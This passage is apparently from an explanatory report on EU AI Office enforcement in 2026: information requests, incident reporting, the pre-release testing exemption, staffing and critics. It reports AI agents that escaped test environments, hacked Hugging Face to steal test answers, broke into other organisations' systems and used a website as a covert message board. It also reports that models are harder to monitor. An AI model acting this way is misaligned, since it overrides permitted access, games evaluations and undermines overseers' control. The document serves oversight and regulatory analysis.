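If Sioli's staff follow the Office's stated preference, they will raise the problem with the provider informally. A provider that values its reputation may fix the model within days. If the provider gives evasive answers, the Commission can send a request for information and must tell the Board. The Office has to consult the Board before running its own tests on the model. There, Denmark's representative can explain the evidence, and other governments can decide to check apps in their own countries.

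The Scientific Panel could intervene even if the Office set the Danish request aside. Harmful manipulation is on the Commission's list of systemic risks, so a majority of the experts could issue an alert if they suspected a risk across the EU.

If the American company had made the app itself, the AI Office would have handled both the app and the model from the start. In Belgium in June 2026, the sister would have found no market surveillance authority to take her complaint.

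## What has the AI Office done since its powers began in August 2026?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its enforcement powers began. By October it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model, though Bloomberg reported that it could soon open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

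Sioli does not appear to have commented publicly on any of this. Henna Virkkunen, Commission spokespeople and unnamed officials have spoken for the Office. They normally handle questions about individual companies, so her silence is no sign that she disagrees.

### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Virkkunen confirmed in an interview with Euractiv that week that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

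The Commission sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they handle safety recommendations from outside. Virkkunen did not name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

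The AI Office has sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Each had either not published the required summary of its training data or not answered the Office's earlier informal questions about copyright.

Virkkunen said that the safety questions did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in very close contact with some of them. A company could therefore avoid a formal request by talking to the Office early. However, Virkkunen did not say that the companies that received one had refused to talk, and Mätzler describes supervision before August as "very cooperative".

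The Office sent requests to only some signatories of the Code, though Christoph wanted them to go to all. This saved its staff work and rewarded companies for being open, but a company may read a request as a sign of distrust.

It is unclear what makes a request "simple". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. To compel a reply, the Commission must adopt a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, where a company can be fined for not replying only after a second request. But Article 101 makes no such distinction, and Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing a request "is finable on its own". A company that ignored the first request would be relying on the Commission not to fine it.

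### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

The Commission began by talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July that they expected more information from both companies. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

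In the autumn, the AI Office sent both companies requests for information after judging the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies.

Virkkunen was less specific in public. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the Office had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", without naming a company. The August requests covered the same topics, so the speech alone does not show that the Office had asked about the incidents. She had given the Scientific Panel more detail five days earlier, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. She said the security questions included whether companies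 run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

In November a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It had also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarising a report by Maximilian Henning).

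It matters legally where the incidents had effects, because the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. An attack on an American company's servers could still reveal such a risk, since the same model could attack a European company. But damage inside the EU would make the Commission's case easier to argue.

### Did OpenAI tell the EU about Hugging Face?

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion, although MEP Brando Benifei reportedly said the EU had learned of it from a company blog. The Commission official quoted by Foo said both companies had informed the Commission bilaterally before the incidents became public. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also states that OpenAI reported the intrusion to the Office.

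The order of events may explain the confusion. Hugging Face published an account of the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Officials could therefore have read Hugging Face's account before hearing from OpenAI. The date of OpenAI's notification is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

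OpenAI was less forthcoming about two other incidents. On 11 September, independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claims about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

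This does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Misuse of a software registry or a small website may not meet this definition. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, and the definition leaves some room for that.

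In early September the Commission had already urged AI companies to take incident reporting seriously. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misbehaving models and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. The Commission's warning, the researchers' revelations, and public criticism from current and former employees of AI companies may each have contributed.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

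Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were being tested when they broke into other organisations' systems, so lawyers doubt that the AI Office can do much about the break-ins.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper by Anselm Küsters for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, concludes that companies have no clear channel for reporting such an incident to the AI Office. The incident happened in an internal test of an unreleased model, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He points out that in aviation, independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

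But one of the two OpenAI models that took part in the attack was GPT-5.6 Sol. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, objects that Sol has been released in Europe and that the Act therefore requires OpenAI to secure it and report serious incidents. If Sol was already on the European market during the test, the exemption should not cover OpenAI's testing of it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that OpenAI had to report the incident, but warns that future ones may not be reportable.

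People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which may give the Commission another argument. Article 55 supports this argument because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. A company would reply that this cannot include tests that Article 2(8) expressly exempts. Both readings are plausible, and no court has ruled on them.

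The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. The Commission could argue that a test meets this definition once an agent escapes onto the internet, but that seems weak because neither company intended its agents to break into anything.

The Commission therefore has a stronger case where a released model was involved in the incident. It also has good reason to ask how a company contains its models even if the incident was exempt, because the same security team and procedures probably protect the models that Europeans already use. Küsters recommends that the Commission clarify the reporting duty for unreleased models through the Code of Practice, guidance or a separate mechanism.

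### Will the Commission open proceedings?

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sources said proceedings could open that month, though the decision might be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Commission has confirmed much less. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission has not said whether it was satisfied with them. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment.

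Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found an infringement. A fine is harder to impose because both companies disclosed the intrusions before 2 August, during the year when the Commission had no enforcement powers. The Commission would have a better case if the companies' risk assessment or security was still inadequate after that date, or if they gave misleading answers to its requests.

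### Staff and reporting tools

In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A Commission official told Soares that the total was 145 by late July. The 34 people in regulation and compliance and the 38 in AI safety made up about half of the Office.

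The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. At the end of August, *L'AI Office si rafforza* (De Biase, 2026) reported that the Office was looking for 40 recruits, including technical experts, lawyers and operational staff. It is unclear whether these include the 38 proposed posts. New staff will need time to learn the work, so they are unlikely to help much with the current questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

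Alessandro Abate, the Office's new Lead Scientific Adviser, is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford. He works on verifying and controlling AI-enabled systems, which is relevant to judging whether a company can contain its agents. His job at the Office covers innovation and adoption as well as testing and evaluating models.

Three new reporting tools give the Office sources of information other than the companies' own management:

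- Anyone can use the complaint tool to report the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises, such as ChatGPT.
- People who work with providers can use the whistleblower tool to report violations securely, whether they concern a finished product or the underlying model.
- Companies that build products on another company's model can report its provider through a separate channel.

The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable for incidents like those of 2026. Outsiders exposed the RubyGems case about four months after it happened, whereas an employee could have reported it within days. The European Commission promises to keep the information confidential but has not published how many reports it has received.

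### Too slow or too heavy?

Critics in Europe mostly want the Office to go further. In July, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that, before the first decisions, her organisation wanted to be on record as calling for the Office to use its powers "actively and early". The European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have also called for strong enforcement of AI rules, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

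The Office has met part of SaferAI's demand by sending requests within a month and putting its safety questions to developers of the most advanced models. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, which supports Touzet's view that the Office should not rely on goodwill. The Commission has not announced any use of its new power to demand access.

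Axel Voss, a German MEP, has complained that enforcement is weak. His complaint matters politically because he belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) places it among criticism in Europe of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's work. The proposed posts would partly address the concern about resources, but they depend on the budget.

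In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain organised an open letter to the European Council, the EU's heads of state and government. Joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two MEPs, they asked for the Act to be fully enforced. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also argued that the EU should be able to check providers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves.

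The letter's most useful point is its demand for verification. The Office needs people and equipment to check whether a company's answers are true. The case for going straight to the toughest measures is weaker while the Commission is still establishing what happened and whether the Act covers it.

The US government is pushing against EU enforcement. After the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened substantial tariffs. He was reacting to a different law, but the leading AI companies are mostly American too. Virkkunen said in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules despite American resistance. She also argued, much as Sioli had a year earlier, that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. There is no public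 evidence that the threats have delayed a case against an AI company, though the Commission as a whole would have to weigh them before imposing a large fine.

The August requests add to the legal costs that AI companies already complain about, and Mätzler says the requests were less simple than their title suggested. But the companies that received copyright questions could largely have avoided them by answering the Office's informal questions and publishing a summary they were already required to publish. The complaint is more justified for OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave information voluntarily and then received repeated requests. They could reasonably ask the Office what a sufficient answer would contain.
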